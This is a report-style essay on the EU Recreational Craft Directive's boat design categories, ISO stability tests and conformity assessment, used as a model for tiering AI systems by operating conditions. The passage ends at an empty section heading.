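# Boat design categories as a model for tiering AI systems by operating conditions

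## Boat design categories and operational design domains

European Union law sorts pleasure boats into four design categories, A to D, by the wind and waves they can withstand. An operational design domain (ODD) is the maker's statement of the conditions in which an automated system, most often a self-driving car, should function. Both describe an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a product should work safely. The boat rules also generally require more outside checking before sale for a boat meant for rough water than for one meant for a canal. A regulator might want to sort AI systems in a similar way.

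*Directive 2013/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), commonly called the Recreational Craft Directive, sets the limits. It covers boats from 2.5 to 24 metres long and water scooters.

| Design category | Wind force (Beaufort scale) | Significant wave height | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 8 | above 4 m | excludes abnormal conditions such as storms, hurricanes and rogue waves |
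| B | up to and including 8 | up to and including 4 m | none |
| C | up to and including 6 | up to and including 2 m | none |
| D | up to and including 4 | up to and including 0.3 m | allows for occasional waves of 0.5 m at most |

### What the two numbers measure

The Beaufort scale runs from 0 for calm air to 12 for a hurricane. Francis Beaufort, a British naval officer, devised it in the early nineteenth century to make the wind entries in ships' logs comparable, and meteorologists later matched its steps to measured speeds. A standard conversion is v = 0.836 × B^1.5, where B is the Beaufort number and v is the average wind speed in metres per second, ten metres above the surface. Force 4 is about 7 m/s, force 6 about 12 and force 8, a gale, about 19. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, and so with the cube of the Beaufort number, which means a force 8 wind pushes on a boat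 eight times as hard as a force 4 wind.

Gusts can exceed the average wind speed by up to 40 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022), which reviewed the categories. At the top of force 8, where the average is roughly 21 m/s, a gust could therefore reach 29 m/s, which would count as force 11 if sustained.

Significant wave height (Hs) is also a statistic, the average height of the highest third of the waves. It is close to what an observer on deck would estimate by eye. The usual statistical model of the sea assumes that wave heights follow a Rayleigh distribution, so the share of waves higher than H is exp(−2(H/Hs)²). About one wave in seven is higher than Hs, and about one in 3,000 is higher than twice Hs. If a wave passes every seven seconds, one that high comes about every six hours. The crew of a category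 B boat who spend a long day at the 4 m limit should expect to meet a wave of 8 m, and a builder who took 4 m as the maximum wave height would be badly wrong.

The table sets minimum wind and wave conditions for category A but no maximums. The upper limit comes from the qualification, which excludes storms. "Storm" is the Beaufort name for force 10, and the European Commission reads the exclusion as an implied limit that rules out force 10 winds and significant wave heights of 8 m. The technical standards that support the directive state upper limits explicitly. A buyer could easily take category A to mean "any weather", and the top class of any scheme copied from this one would invite the same mistake.

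The dividing lines between categories match sea conditions only roughly. In the sea-state tables of the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, 4 m waves fit wind force 7 better than force 8, and the Commission concedes that the steps between categories are larger and more unequal than those tables would give. The UK Government's *Consultation on Proposal for a Directive on Recreational Craft and Personal Watercraft* (2012) records a complaint that category C spans far too wide a range, given that most boats built for it never go out in waves above one metre. In its 2022 review the Commission considered splitting C and D in two, and also redrawing every range to fit the meteorologists' tables. It rejected both options because builders would have had to redesign and recertify some models, and standards bodies would have had to revise 23 standards, for no safety gain that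 it could find. The scheme can therefore work with cut-offs that are partly convention, but it needs measurable quantities, here wind force and wave height, on which to set them.

### Why the names went

For its first two decades, the scheme had names as well as letters. *Directive 94/25/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1994) called A "ocean", B "offshore", C "inshore" and D "sheltered waters", and described a kind of voyage for each. An ocean boat was for extended voyages and had to be largely self-sufficient. An inshore boat was for coastal waters, large bays, estuaries, lakes and rivers. In 2003 the European Parliament and Council kept the names but excluded abnormal conditions from A and lowered the wave limit for D from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, while allowing for occasional 0.5 m waves, for example from a passing vessel.

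These titles can mislead because they name places, while the categories describe conditions. The European Parliament (2012), in a committee report on the replacement directive, called the titles "potentially misleading for users" and set out where each set of conditions can occur. Category A conditions can arise on an ocean crossing, but also inshore, where wind and waves have had several hundred nautical miles of open water to build. Category D conditions occur on sheltered inland waters and, in fine weather, on the coast. The same stretch of coast can therefore be suitable for a D boat in the morning and require a much stronger boat by night. An owner who correctly follows the label and keeps an "inshore" boat inshore may still be in danger.

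The Commission's 2011 proposal left the categories alone, and the UK Government thought that altering the format would cause confusion. It preferred to have manufacturers explain the intended conditions in the owner's manual. Malcolm Harbour, the British member of the European Parliament who steered the file, pushed for the change. In the debate record, the European Parliament's *Rekreacijska plovila i osobna plovila na vodomlazni pogon* (2013), he told the chamber that the idea came from his committee, not the Commission, and that Parliament's own impact assessment had persuaded the Council, where the national governments sit. Antonio Tajani replied for the Commission that manufacturers and customers were used to the existing categories, and that the Commission had accepted only a change of wording. Wired-Gov's *MEPs close deal with Council on safer, greener watercraft* (2013) reported in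 May that the deal dropped the four category names but kept the four letters.

In the final text, the European Parliament and Council explained that the titles should be based only on "the essential environmental conditions for navigation", meaning wind force and significant wave height, so that people know clearly what environment a boat can cope with. They left the numerical limits unchanged. Labels for AI systems can have the same fault of naming a place instead of the conditions there. "For office use", for example, doesn't specify which inputs a system can handle, and those in an office can range from a routine letter to a fraudulent payment request written to fool the person or AI system reading it.

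### The legal machinery around the letter

A boat's design category letter has value because of the regulatory system behind it, which the EU uses for many kinds of product. The law sets only essential requirements, such as sufficient stability for the boat's design category. European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and Cenelec, then write the technical detail. Once the Commission publishes the reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it serves as a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. A typical example is EN ISO 15085:2024, on preventing falls overboard and getting back aboard (European Commission, 2026). Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a builder may prove compliance another way, though this usually takes more work.

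When the law requires an outside check, a notified body carries it out. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national government has appointed to assess products against EU law and has "notified" to the Commission. By then affixing the CE marking, the manufacturer declares that the product meets all applicable requirements and takes full responsibility for that claim. On a boat, the marking goes on the builder's plate, next to the category letter, maximum load and recommended number of people.

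The design category sets how severe the requirements are, and engineers turn those requirements into stability and flooding tests. Together with the boat's length, the category also helps determine the conformity assessment module, the procedure by which the builder must show compliance. These procedures range from self-declaration to full outside examination. The rules could change. British Marine's *Targeted survey allows industry to feed into the EU's evaluation* (2025) announced that consultants for the Commission were collecting views on whether the directive still fits the market.

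### The same idea in automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles have their own version of the operating envelope, the operational design domain (ODD). Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, takes its definition of an ODD from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary maintained by the engineering body SAE International. J3016 defines an ODD as the set of conditions that engineers specifically designed a vehicle, or one of its automated features, to work in. An ODD can include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent.

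Suppose a car can drive itself on motorways, but its cameras work poorly in bright, low-angle sunlight. The maker should then include lighting conditions in the ODD. According to Hawkins, the maker must also show that the car drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by moving to a minimum-risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

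A boat's design category covers only the first of those duties. A hull rated for force 6 must withstand that wind, but the skipper is responsible for detecting force 7, and has a forecast and a harbour to run to. An automated system with no human operator must do part of the skipper's work itself, so the evidence of safety has to cover that part as well.

ODDs are also harder to rank than design categories, which matters for tiers. Boat categories use four letters on a shared scale, so a buyer can easily rank boats by them. Each maker writes its own ODD, in as much detail as the product needs, so there may be no way to rank two of them. For example, one car may handle rain but not tunnels, while another handles tunnels but not rain. ODDs can also include places, which the EU removed from its boat categories in 2013. Restricting a car to a place can make sense if the car depends on a detailed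 map, but the place doesn't reliably indicate how hard the driving will be, just as "inshore" didn't reliably indicate how rough the water would be.

An ODD is also only as good as its list of conditions. Hawkins warns that the safety work may never consider an important condition that the list omits, and none of the published checklists can guarantee completeness. Listing the conditions was easier for boats, since sailors had known for centuries that wind and waves were the conditions to worry about.

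### Learned behaviour

The list is hardest to write for systems that learn. For an ordinary ship's autopilot, an engineer writes a rule, for instance that the rudder angle equals a constant times the error in heading, and anyone with the rule can work out what the autopilot will do when the boat is ten degrees off course. Developers of a learned system instead choose a flexible mathematical function with many adjustable values (billions, in a large language model), feed it examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts the values until the outputs score well. The result is called learned behaviour because it comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. A steering system trained on recordings of skilled helmsmen might do better than the rule in an awkward following sea, but its developers have to run it to find out what it will do ten degrees off course, in a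 cross sea, at dusk.

Training and testing can only sample the conditions of use. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in service differ from the data it was trained or tested on. Low sun is an example if most of the training images were taken around midday. Developers can look for gaps in their training and test data by comparing the data with an ODD, as Hawkins recommends, but this finds gaps only along the dimensions the ODD lists.

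Boats also fail outside the conditions they were designed for, sometimes suddenly. A hull leans further as the wind rises, and past a certain angle it capsizes. A naval architect can calculate that angle before launch from the hull's shape and weight distribution, but no comparable calculation exists for a large learned system. Such a system may cope with a change that looks drastic to a person and fail on one that looks trivial.

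### The question

Could regulators and developers assure AI systems in tiers set by the conditions the systems are built for? Assurance means the evidence and checking that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. A tier is a class of systems that must meet the same requirements and undergo the same depth of checking. The boat rules and the work on operational design domains (ODDs) developed separately, and the comparison between them is this report's own, not an existing proposal.

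For boat design categories to work as a model for AI, several things that boatbuilders can take for granted would have to be true of AI systems too. A few measurable conditions would have to account for most of the danger, and users would need to be able to look them up, as sailors look up a forecast. The conditions would also have to line up in order of severity. A category B boat is safe on a canal, but it is far from obvious that an AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools or software rather than only producing text) will handle a simple refund request safely because it can run a large software project safely. Tests at some points within a tier would have to predict behaviour across the rest of it. During use, a person or a runtime monitor (a component that checks whether the system is still within its envelope) would have to notice when conditions had moved outside that envelope.

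Tiering AI systems this way would also require operating conditions that do not depend on the system. A boat's design category has no effect on how steep the waves are, but people who want to misuse an AI system study its weaknesses and choose their inputs accordingly.

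## How wind and wave limits become tests on a boat

A builder can show that a new yacht belongs in category B without sailing it through a gale. Most of the evidence comes from calm-water tests, plans and calculations. ISO 12217-2, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the method for sailing boats with hulls of 6 to 24 metres.

The thresholds below come from IMCI's *ISO 12217-2 Sailing Boats*, a boat certification body's worksheets for the 2013 edition of the standard. They still appear to be valid. ISO's *Small craft* (2022), the current edition, is a minor revision of a 2015 version and lists no new thresholds among its changes. Sail Canada's *Stability Screening*, the national sailing federation's guidance for race organisers, gives the same minimums for the three main criteria. ISO's *Small craft* (2026), a draft of the next edition, keeps all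 three minimums, and ISO plans to publish the final text in August 2027.

### The righting lever

Two forces act on a floating boat. Its weight pulls down through the centre of gravity, and the water pushes up through the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the boat is upright, both forces act along the same vertical line. When the wind heels the boat (tips it sideways), the underwater part changes shape and its centre moves towards the low side. The upward push then acts to one side of the weight, and the two forces together turn the boat back towards upright.

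Naval architects call that horizontal distance the righting lever, or GZ. The righting moment, or turning effect, is m × g × GZ, where m is the boat's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². For a 5,000 kg boat with a GZ of 0.5 m, this is about 24,500 newton metres, the same as a 75 kg person standing at the end of a 33 m plank would exert.

As a typical yacht heels further, GZ rises from zero to a peak, then falls back to zero at the angle of vanishing stability. A boat left to itself comes back up unless it heels past that angle, in which case it rolls on until it floats upside down.

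The area under the GZ curve, up to the vanishing angle, measures the energy a wave must supply to capsize the boat. The standard multiplies this area by the boat's mass to get the righting energy in kilogram-metre-degrees. Category A requires 172,000 kilogram-metre-degrees, or about 29 kilojoules, which is enough to lift a 5,000 kg boat 60 cm. Category B requires 57,000, enough to lift the same boat 20 cm.

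ISO's definition of the vanishing angle treats every opening as watertight, so flooding needs a separate check. The downflooding angle is the heel at which an opening that could let water in, such as a hatch or vent, goes under. A boat with a vanishing angle of 120° may still sink if its main hatch goes under at 35°. Openings must also be a minimum height above the water when the boat is upright. That minimum is one-fifteenth of the hull length, adjusted for the size and position of the opening.

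To draw the GZ curve, an architect needs the shape of the hull, which is in the plans, and the height of the centre of gravity, which depends on everything the builder put in. An inclining experiment finds that height. Someone moves a known weight across the deck in flat water and measures the small heel it causes. Moving 50 kg sideways by 3 m might heel a 5,000 kg yacht by less than two degrees. ISO notes that this measurement, together with the hull's shape and waterline, is enough to calculate all the stability figures for an undamaged boat, including the righting lever at 90° or 120°.

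The result also depends on what is aboard. IMCI has the assessor calculate the vanishing angle and the stability index twice, once for a boat with a minimum crew and almost nothing in its tanks, and once for a loaded boat at the end of a passage, with its tanks at 10 per cent and nine-tenths of the food gone. Fuel and water usually sit low in the hull, so a boat that has used them up can be less stable than when it left port.

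### The thresholds

A single-hulled boat can reach category A or B only if it is fully enclosed and passes every calculated test. Fully enclosed broadly means that the boat has a watertight deck and a cockpit that drains quickly. The main tests are as follows, with m in kilograms.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downflooding angle, at least | 40° | 40° | 35° | 30° |
| Angle of vanishing stability, at least | 130 − m/500, never under 100° | 130 − m/200, never under 95° | 90° | 75° |
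| Righting energy, at least (kg·m·deg) | 172,000 | 57,000 | none | none |
| Stability index (STIX), above | 32 | 23 | 14 | 5 |

A builder cannot make up for failing one row by doing better on another. The mass terms lower the required vanishing angle for heavier boats, presumably because a wave needs more energy to roll them. The required angle stops falling at 15,000 kg in category A and at 7,000 kg in category B. Heavier boats have also been able to qualify for category B with a minimum vanishing angle of 75° instead of 95° if they have enough buoyancy to stay afloat when flooded and meet some further conditions. The 2026 draft removes this option.

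The stability index combines seven properties of the boat with its length into one score:

STIX = (7 + 2.25 L) × F^0.5

L is a base length in metres, equal to (2 × waterline length + hull length) / 3. F is the product of seven factors, each comparing a property of the boat with a reference value. A factor raises the score if it is above 1 and lowers it if it is below 1. The standard sets a minimum and maximum for each factor, so one extraordinary feature cannot make up for an otherwise poor boat.

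The F a boat needs to reach category A depends heavily on its length, because the same wave affects a smaller boat more. A boat with an L of 6 m needs an F of 2.4, while one with an L of 15 m needs only 0.62.

### A worked boat

Take a boat of 5,000 kg with an L of 10 m. The bracket in the formula comes to 29.5, and the requirements work out like this:

| Requirement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
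| Angle of vanishing stability | 120° | 105° | 90° | 75° |
| Area under the GZ curve (m·deg) | 34.4 | 11.4 | none | none |
| F | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The following details of the boat are invented but plausible. Its hull is 11 m long and 3.5 m wide, or 9.5 m by 3.0 m at the waterline, and it carries 60 m² of sail centred 6 m above the water. Its vanishing angle is 125°, the area under its GZ curve is 45 m·deg, and its righting lever is still 0.40 m when the boat lies on its side at 90°. The main hatch is the first opening to go under, at 105°. For simplicity, this example uses the same figures for both loading conditions.

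| Factor | What raises it | Limits | This boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic stability | a large area under the GZ curve for the boat's length | 0.5–1.5 | 0.858 |
| Inversion recovery | a high vanishing angle | 0.4–1.5 | 1.026 |
| Knockdown recovery | righting moment at 90°, relative to the size and height of the sails | 0.5–1.5 | 1.106 |
| Displacement-length | weight, relative to length | 0.75–1.25 | 0.944 |
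| Beam-displacement | a hull neither very wide nor very narrow for its weight | 0.75–1.25 | 1.035 |
| Wind moment | needing a strong wind to push the main openings under | 0.5–1.0 | 1.000 |
| Downflooding | openings that stay dry to a large angle | 0.5–1.25 | 1.167 |

The product F is 1.11, so STIX is 29.5 × √1.11, or 31.1. The boat passes the vanishing-angle test for category A by five degrees, and its righting energy of 225,000 is well above the minimum. But it misses the STIX threshold by less than one point, so it goes into category B.

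The builder could move the hatch so that it submerges at 112° of heel instead of 105°. The downflooding factor would then rise to 1.244 and STIX to 32.1, moving the boat up to category A even though it would handle a storm about the same. Any tiering scheme has thresholds like this, and designers will adjust their designs to just meet them.

Monsalve Prieto (2024), in *Design of a 30 ft high-performance racing yacht*, applied the same tests to her own design for a category A boat. The yacht is about 9 m long and weighs 2,852 kg with a minimum crew. It passed on STIX with more than 10 per cent to spare, and its entrance hatch would stay dry until the boat heeled over 100° past the required 40°. But at that weight the formula requires a vanishing angle of 124.3°, which the design exceeded by less than 1 per cent. This did not alarm her, because slight changes to the equipment on board or the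 precision of the mould could easily improve the figure. Such changes could just as easily push the finished boat below the limit, so the calculation needs repeating with measured weights.

Her yacht also shows why the choice of measured quantity matters. According to Sail Canada, the first edition of the standard set a minimum sailing weight, 3,000 kg for category A and 1,500 kg for B, instead of a minimum righting energy. Weight is far easier to find than righting energy, which requires the area under a curve, and Sail Canada still accepts weight when nobody knows the righting energy. Under the old rule, this yacht would have been too light for A, even though it has enough of the righting energy for which weight was a proxy.

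### Tests in the water

Builders of category C and D boats can use the same calculations or choose a practical test. In the knockdown-recovery test, people pull the boat over by its mast. For category C they bring the masthead down to the water and hold it there for 60 seconds, and for category D they hold the mast horizontal for 10 seconds. When they let go, the boat must right itself and float well enough for its crew to pump or bail it out.

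A boat whose crew can right it by hand, such as a sailing dinghy, may take a capsize-recovery test instead. It must float for more than five minutes after a full capsize, the crew must get it upright in under five minutes, and it must then support a 75 kg person while they bail.

In the wind stiffness test, testers heel the boat with a line from the mast, measure the pull, and convert it into the wind speed that would heel the boat to the same angle. The calculated version takes the wind's heeling moment on an upright boat as 0.75 × v² × A × h, where v is wind speed in metres per second, A is sail area and h is the vertical distance from the centre of the sails to the underwater hull. The boat must settle at a heel angle below both 45° and its downflooding angle.

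### How the loads grow

The square of the wind speed in that formula explains why the categories are further apart than their labels suggest. The energy of waves also grows with a square, in this case of their height. A sea with a significant wave height of 4 m carries about 10 kilojoules per square metre of surface, and a 2 m sea carries a quarter of that. The maximum conditions in Sail Canada's summary of ISO 12217-2 give these ratios:

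| Category | Wind (knots) | Wind pressure, D = 1 | Significant wave height (m) | Wave energy, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 27 | 3.2 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 40 | 7.1 | 4 | 64 |
| A | 55 | 13.4 | 7 | 196 |

The top row of limits, 55 knots and 7 m, corresponds to Beaufort force 10, although the European Commission interprets the directive as excluding force 10.

Wave energy increases most at the bottom of the scale, from category D to C. From B to A, it triples, and so does the minimum righting energy, from 57,000 to 172,000. The match may be a coincidence, but an increase of about that size makes sense.

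A boat's design category also affects how strong its hull must be. A companion standard, ISO 12215-5, sets the pressures that hull panels must withstand and multiplies them by a design category factor. The Iranian Classification Society, whose rules follow that standard, gives the factor as 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.4 for D. ISO's *Small craft* (2019), the current edition of the hull standard, retains the factor and does not list it among the main changes. The stress in a flat panel that bends under pressure varies with the inverse square of its thickness, so, other things being equal, a category D panel can be about 63 per cent as thick as the same panel in category A.

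The pressure factor falls much more slowly than wave energy does. This is probably partly because much of the load on a hull slamming into a wave comes from the boat's own speed and weight, and crews slow down in rough water. ISO explicitly assumes that the crew will handle the boat with good seamanship and at a speed that suits the sea, and says the calculated dimensions are adequate if they do. The rules also raise the pressure for some light, stable sailing boats in categories A and B, because these slam harder when sailing towards the wind.

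### Why a few tests can stand for many seas

A category B boat may meet thousands of combinations of wind, waves, heading and load, but nobody tests more than a handful. Four features of boats and the sea make testing so few reasonable, and regulators could not assume that any of them holds for a learned AI system.

The design categories are ordered by severity because the wind and wave limits rise together from one category to the next. Every condition within category C is also within B, and the test thresholds rise in the same order, so a boat fit for B is fit for C without another test. Individual conditions can't always be ranked this way. A lake in a gale can have a force 8 wind and 1 m waves, while an ocean swell can be 4 m high on a day with no wind, and neither is simply worse than the other. The order also covers only wind and waves; for example, an ocean yacht that needs 2 m of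 water will run aground in a shallower canal where a category D dinghy floats.

**Boat design categories use two variables, wind and waves.** Most of what heels, floods or breaks an intact boat in open water comes from these two, and the wind raises most of the waves. A skipper could add detail about wave period, direction, current and temperature. The European Commission explains that the categories combine wind and waves so that a boat can withstand their joint effect, whichever dominates. NATO and the World Meteorological Organization use the same pair to classify sea states.

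Sea conditions do not depend on a boat's design, so wave records from past decades remain a fair guide to what a new design will meet. A boat's certificate can, however, affect its owner's decisions. Someone with an A on the builder's plate may set out in weather that would have kept them at home in a category C boat, and so may meet 4 m seas more often.

**Known physics links the tests to untested conditions.** The inclining experiment is the best example. An architect can heel a boat two degrees in a harbour and predict its righting lever at 120°, because the hull's shape and the laws of buoyancy are the same at both angles. The plans show when the deck edge goes under and how that bends the righting-lever curve, so the architect need not wonder whether the boat will start to behave in some new way at 70°.

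For a single-hulled boat, however, no formula in the calculated tests takes wave height as an input, and the theory of buoyancy does not establish that a boat with a STIX of 23 can survive a 4 m sea while a boat with 22 cannot. Waves capsize boats through violent, brief motions that a GZ curve, which describes a boat at rest in flat water, captures only indirectly. Physics therefore gives a dependable ranking of boats, but a committee had to judge how much calm-water stability was enough for each category. That judgement is easier to trust because people have long sailed boats of known shape in known weather.

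### What wind force and wave height leave out

ISO opens the standard by cautioning that compliance "does not guarantee total safety". The tests cover intact boats, so they don't account for a collision that opens the hull. They also exclude the effects of towing, fishing, dredging and lifting. Some openings count as closed because they are labelled to be kept shut under way, so the result holds only if the crew keeps them shut.

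The design categories set limits on wind and significant wave height, but neither measures how steep the waves are, and steep, breaking waves are the ones that roll boats over. In a tidal race, where a strong current runs against the waves, they bunch together and steepen, even if the wind is only a breeze. A wave with a period of five seconds cannot travel against a current of more than about 2 m/s, or four knots, and will generally break before the current reaches that speed.

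Waves can also break where the water suddenly gets shallower. A wave breaks when the water is only a little deeper than the wave is high, so a 2 m wave breaks in about 2.5 m of water, and the occasional 4 m wave in the same sea breaks in about 5 m. A category C boat can spend an afternoon offshore, comfortably within its wind and wave limits, and then capsize on the sandbar at the harbour entrance on its way home.

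## Who checks the boat, what the buyer is told, and how well it has worked

A builder has an interest in the result of a stability calculation, so the law has to specify how much of the work an outsider must check. Article 20 of the Recreational Craft Directive does this by limiting the builder's choice of conformity assessment module according to the boat's design category and hull length.

### From self-declaration to full outside assessment

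The EU has one menu of assessment modules for many kinds of product. Under Module A, which is self-declaration, the builder does the tests and calculations, keeps the technical file and signs the declaration, and no outsider has to look at the design before the boat goes on sale. Module A1 adds a requirement that a notified body take responsibility for checking stability and buoyancy on one or several boats that represent the builder's production. The general EU menu permits accredited in-house laboratories, but the European Parliament and Council ruled them out for these checks, so the supervisor must come from outside the firm.

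The remaining modules amount to full outside assessment. In module B, a notified body studies the plans and supporting documents, inspects samples of critical parts and issues a certificate for the type. That certificate covers only the design, so the builder must add module C, D, E or F to cover the boats it produces. Module C relies on the builder's own assurance that each boat matches the certified type. In D and E, the notified body audits the builder's quality system, and in F it checks all or a sample of the finished boats. Module G suits a one-off yacht, because the notified body examines that individual boat. In module H, the notified body approves and audits the builder's quality system from design to final testing.

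The table gives the lightest route open to a builder, who may always choose a stricter one.

| Design category | Hull from 2.5 m to under 12 m | Hull from 12 m to 24 m |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | supervised tests (A1) | full outside assessment (B with C, D, E or F; or G; or H) |
| C | self-declaration (A) if the builder follows the harmonised standards for stability and buoyancy, otherwise supervised tests (A1) | full outside assessment |
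| D | self-declaration (A) | self-declaration (A) |

An 11 m boat in category B therefore needs at least supervised tests of stability and buoyancy. A 13 m boat in category C needs full outside assessment, even though its limit is a 2 m sea. If the builder puts the same boat in category D, self-declaration is enough.

The four categories lead to only three levels of checking, because A and B always get the same treatment, as does C from 12 m upwards. Length can also matter more than sea conditions. Supervised tests are enough to bring an 11 m yacht for ocean conditions to market, but not the 13 m category C boat, which is meant for much gentler water. Article 20 gives no reason, but a larger boat usually carries more people, so a design mistake can drown more of them. Anyone who copied the scheme for AI would have to choose an equivalent of length, because the severity of the conditions does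 not alone determine how much harm a failure can do.

A builder of small category C boats who follows the harmonised standards for stability and buoyancy may check the boat without outside review, but one who uses another method must bring in a notified body. The rule lets builders apply a settled method themselves but not judge whether a new one is good enough, so an AI regulator could borrow it only for properties that have a settled test.

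A few products have their own assessment rules. Makers of water scooters may declare compliance themselves, but a notified body must assess certain components sold separately, such as fuel tanks and steering gear. A lake boat whose maker declared its compliance can therefore contain a fuel tank that a notified body had to assess. Exhaust and noise have separate procedures that don't depend on the design category.

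For a self-declared boat, the first outsider to check the builder's work may be a government inspector, after the boat has gone on sale. These inspections are a weak safeguard. Consultants who evaluated the directive for the Commission raised concerns about limited resources, uneven checks, and the difficulty of policing imports and online sales, according to the trade association European Boating Industry's note on a May 2026 meeting, *EBI joins RCD Expert Group discusses evaluation of Recreational Craft Directive*. Self-declaration saves small builders money, and more than half of European boating firms are micro-enterprises. But an error in the builder's calculation may go unnoticed until an inspection or an accident reveals it.

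### The plate and the manual

The builder's plate shows the boat's maximum load next to the category letter. That load includes people, provisions and loose equipment, but not the contents of full built-in tanks.

One boat may carry two categories with different maximum loads. Its plate might list six people and 600 kg for category B, and eight people and 800 kg for category C. The European Parliament and Council tie a boat's buoyancy requirement to both its category and its maximum recommended load. An extra 300 kg in an open boat with a waterline area of 10 m² sinks it by about 3 cm, which brings every opening closer to the water. Passengers who sit high or crowd to one side reduce the safety margin further.

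The category letter describes a boat with a stated load, so the same hull can need a different letter when it carries more. This is one of the scheme's more useful features for AI, because the same model may do little harm with permission to read files and a great deal with permission to make payments.

The plate shows the category letter but need not state the wind force and wave height it stands for. The owner needs the manual for those. The manual must contain all the information necessary for safe use, particularly on set-up, maintenance, regular operation and risk prevention.

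The directive governs the boat as a product, so neither the plate nor the manual restricts where or when the owner may sail. Taking a category D dinghy out in a gale is foolish but does not break the directive. National governments may regulate navigation on their own waters, and some countries have separate rules for commercial boats. The UK, for example, certifies small commercial vessels according to how far they go from a safe haven.

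The European Commission leaves users to check the state of the sea before they depart. It warns that some users may confuse the conditions a boat can withstand with those in the marine forecast. The design category therefore protects only a skipper who reads a forecast, compares it correctly with the category's limits and is willing to stay in port.

### When a change to the boat voids the old answer

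The directive treats later work on a boat, such as replacing the engine or rebuilding the superstructure, as a major craft conversion if it changes the means of propulsion, involves a major engine modification, or alters the boat so much that it may no longer meet the essential requirements. Whoever puts the converted boat on the market or into service must then arrange a post-construction assessment, in which a notified body examines that individual boat. The same duty can apply to a private importer when the manufacturer never did an assessment, or to someone who sells a home-built boat within five years of first using it.

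Owners and authorities do not always agree on when the duty begins. In *Future revision of the EU Recreational Craft Directive*, the European Boating Association and European Boating Industry, which represent boat users and the industry, complain that national authorities interpret "major craft conversion" differently, and they want a common interpretation across the EU. They also say that the cost of an assessment can deter owners from fitting cleaner engines, and they question how anyone could enforce the duty on boats already in use. The evaluators who reported in 2026 also found that new technology and market changes were putting the conversion rules under strain.

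An inspector can see physical changes to a boat, such as a different engine or a taller cabin. AI developers can change a system's behaviour by updating a model or rewriting its instructions, without the user seeing any sign of it, and they do so far more often than owners rebuild yachts. A tier for AI would need a much clearer rule for when to reassess a system than the one used for boats.

Ordinary ageing does not trigger a new assessment, and neither does a repair that only restores the boat to its earlier state, even if it is done badly.

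### What the 2022 review examined

The directive required the Commission to report by January 2022 on how the design categories affected consumers and manufacturers, and on whether the categories needed subdividing. The Commission hired the consultants TNO, Panteia and Emisia, who finished their *Review study on the Recreational Craft Directive 2013/53/EU* in September 2021. Much of the study concerned engine emissions. For the design categories, the consultants reviewed accident reports, compared the categories' limits with meteorologists' sea states, estimated the cost of changes, and consulted public authorities, notified bodies, and associations of manufacturers and users. The Commission also drew on national governments' accounts of how the directive was working, and published its own report in July 2022.

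The Commission judged wind and waves to be sound criteria, although the limits did not quite match the meteorologists' tables. The consultants estimated that splitting categories C and D would cost several million euros, which no gain in safety could justify, and that revising the standards alone would cost up to several hundred thousand.

The Commission reports that consumers understand the categories well, but also that significant wave height, maximum wave height, average wind and gusts need a fuller explanation. These findings seem at odds, because the categories are defined in those terms. A person who does not know what significant wave height means has not understood a limit of 2 m. The consultation may also have overstated consumers' understanding, since it went to their associations, whose staff presumably know more than a first-time buyer.

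Confusing gusts with average wind is an easy mistake with large effects. A forecast of 13 m/s is just inside category C, but a gust 40 per cent stronger would briefly put almost twice as much pressure on the sails as the forecast wind.

The Commission favoured keeping the design categories as they were, possibly adding an explicit upper limit for category A and better explanations at the next revision. Manufacturers would face no redesign or certification costs as a result.

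### How much an absence of accidents proves

As its main safety evidence, the Commission says that the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) had not reported any accident caused by weather or environmental conditions while a boat was within the limits of its design category. This absence of reports does not by itself prove that the limits work.

EMSA's database is a poor source on such accidents, however, because it depends largely on a 2009 directive on marine accident investigation that exempts accidents involving only private pleasure craft. If a family's category C boat capsizes in a force 5 wind, national authorities may well investigate, but the directive does not oblige them to.

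An empty accident database is much weaker evidence of safety when few accidents are recorded. Suppose N is the expected number of relevant accidents over some period, and p is the share that reaches the database. If accidents are independent, the chance that the database contains none is exp(−pN), which falls below 5 per cent once pN exceeds about 3. With complete reporting, an empty database would therefore be good evidence that N is no more than about 3. If only one accident in 50 is recorded, N could be 150 and the database would still have a one-in-twenty chance of being empty.

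Even when an accident is reported, an investigator who wants to put it in the Commission's category must know the wind and waves at the place and time, compare them with the conditions the boat's letter covers, and decide that the weather was the cause. Few small-boat accidents are investigated that thoroughly. Investigators may also disagree about whether the sea or the crew was to blame when a boat floods through an open hatch in a rough sea.

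The safety record also depends on how often boats are used near their limits. The European Boating Association and European Boating Industry count more than 6 million existing boats and put average use at only 35 to 50 hours a year, presumably mostly in pleasant weather. A category C boat that is never used in waves above 1 m adds a safe year to the record but no evidence of how it behaves in 2 m waves. The record is therefore equally consistent with limits that are about right and limits that are far too cautious.

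Still, the absence of reports makes a gross error in the limits unlikely. If category C boats had regularly capsized in moderate winds, coroners, insurers and newspapers would have noticed, and the authorities and notified bodies that the consultants contacted would have had every reason to mention it. The absence of reports cannot show whether the line between C and B belongs at 2 m or 2.5 m, but the Commission did not need to know that to decide against an expensive change with no known benefit.

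The review also did not compare the accident rates of self-declared boats with those of boats assessed by an outside body, so it offers no evidence on whether graduated checking makes boats safer. That is what someone designing tiers for AI would most want to know. The comparison would be hard to make because outside assessment goes mostly to larger boats and boats for rougher water.

### The loss of Cheeki Rafiki

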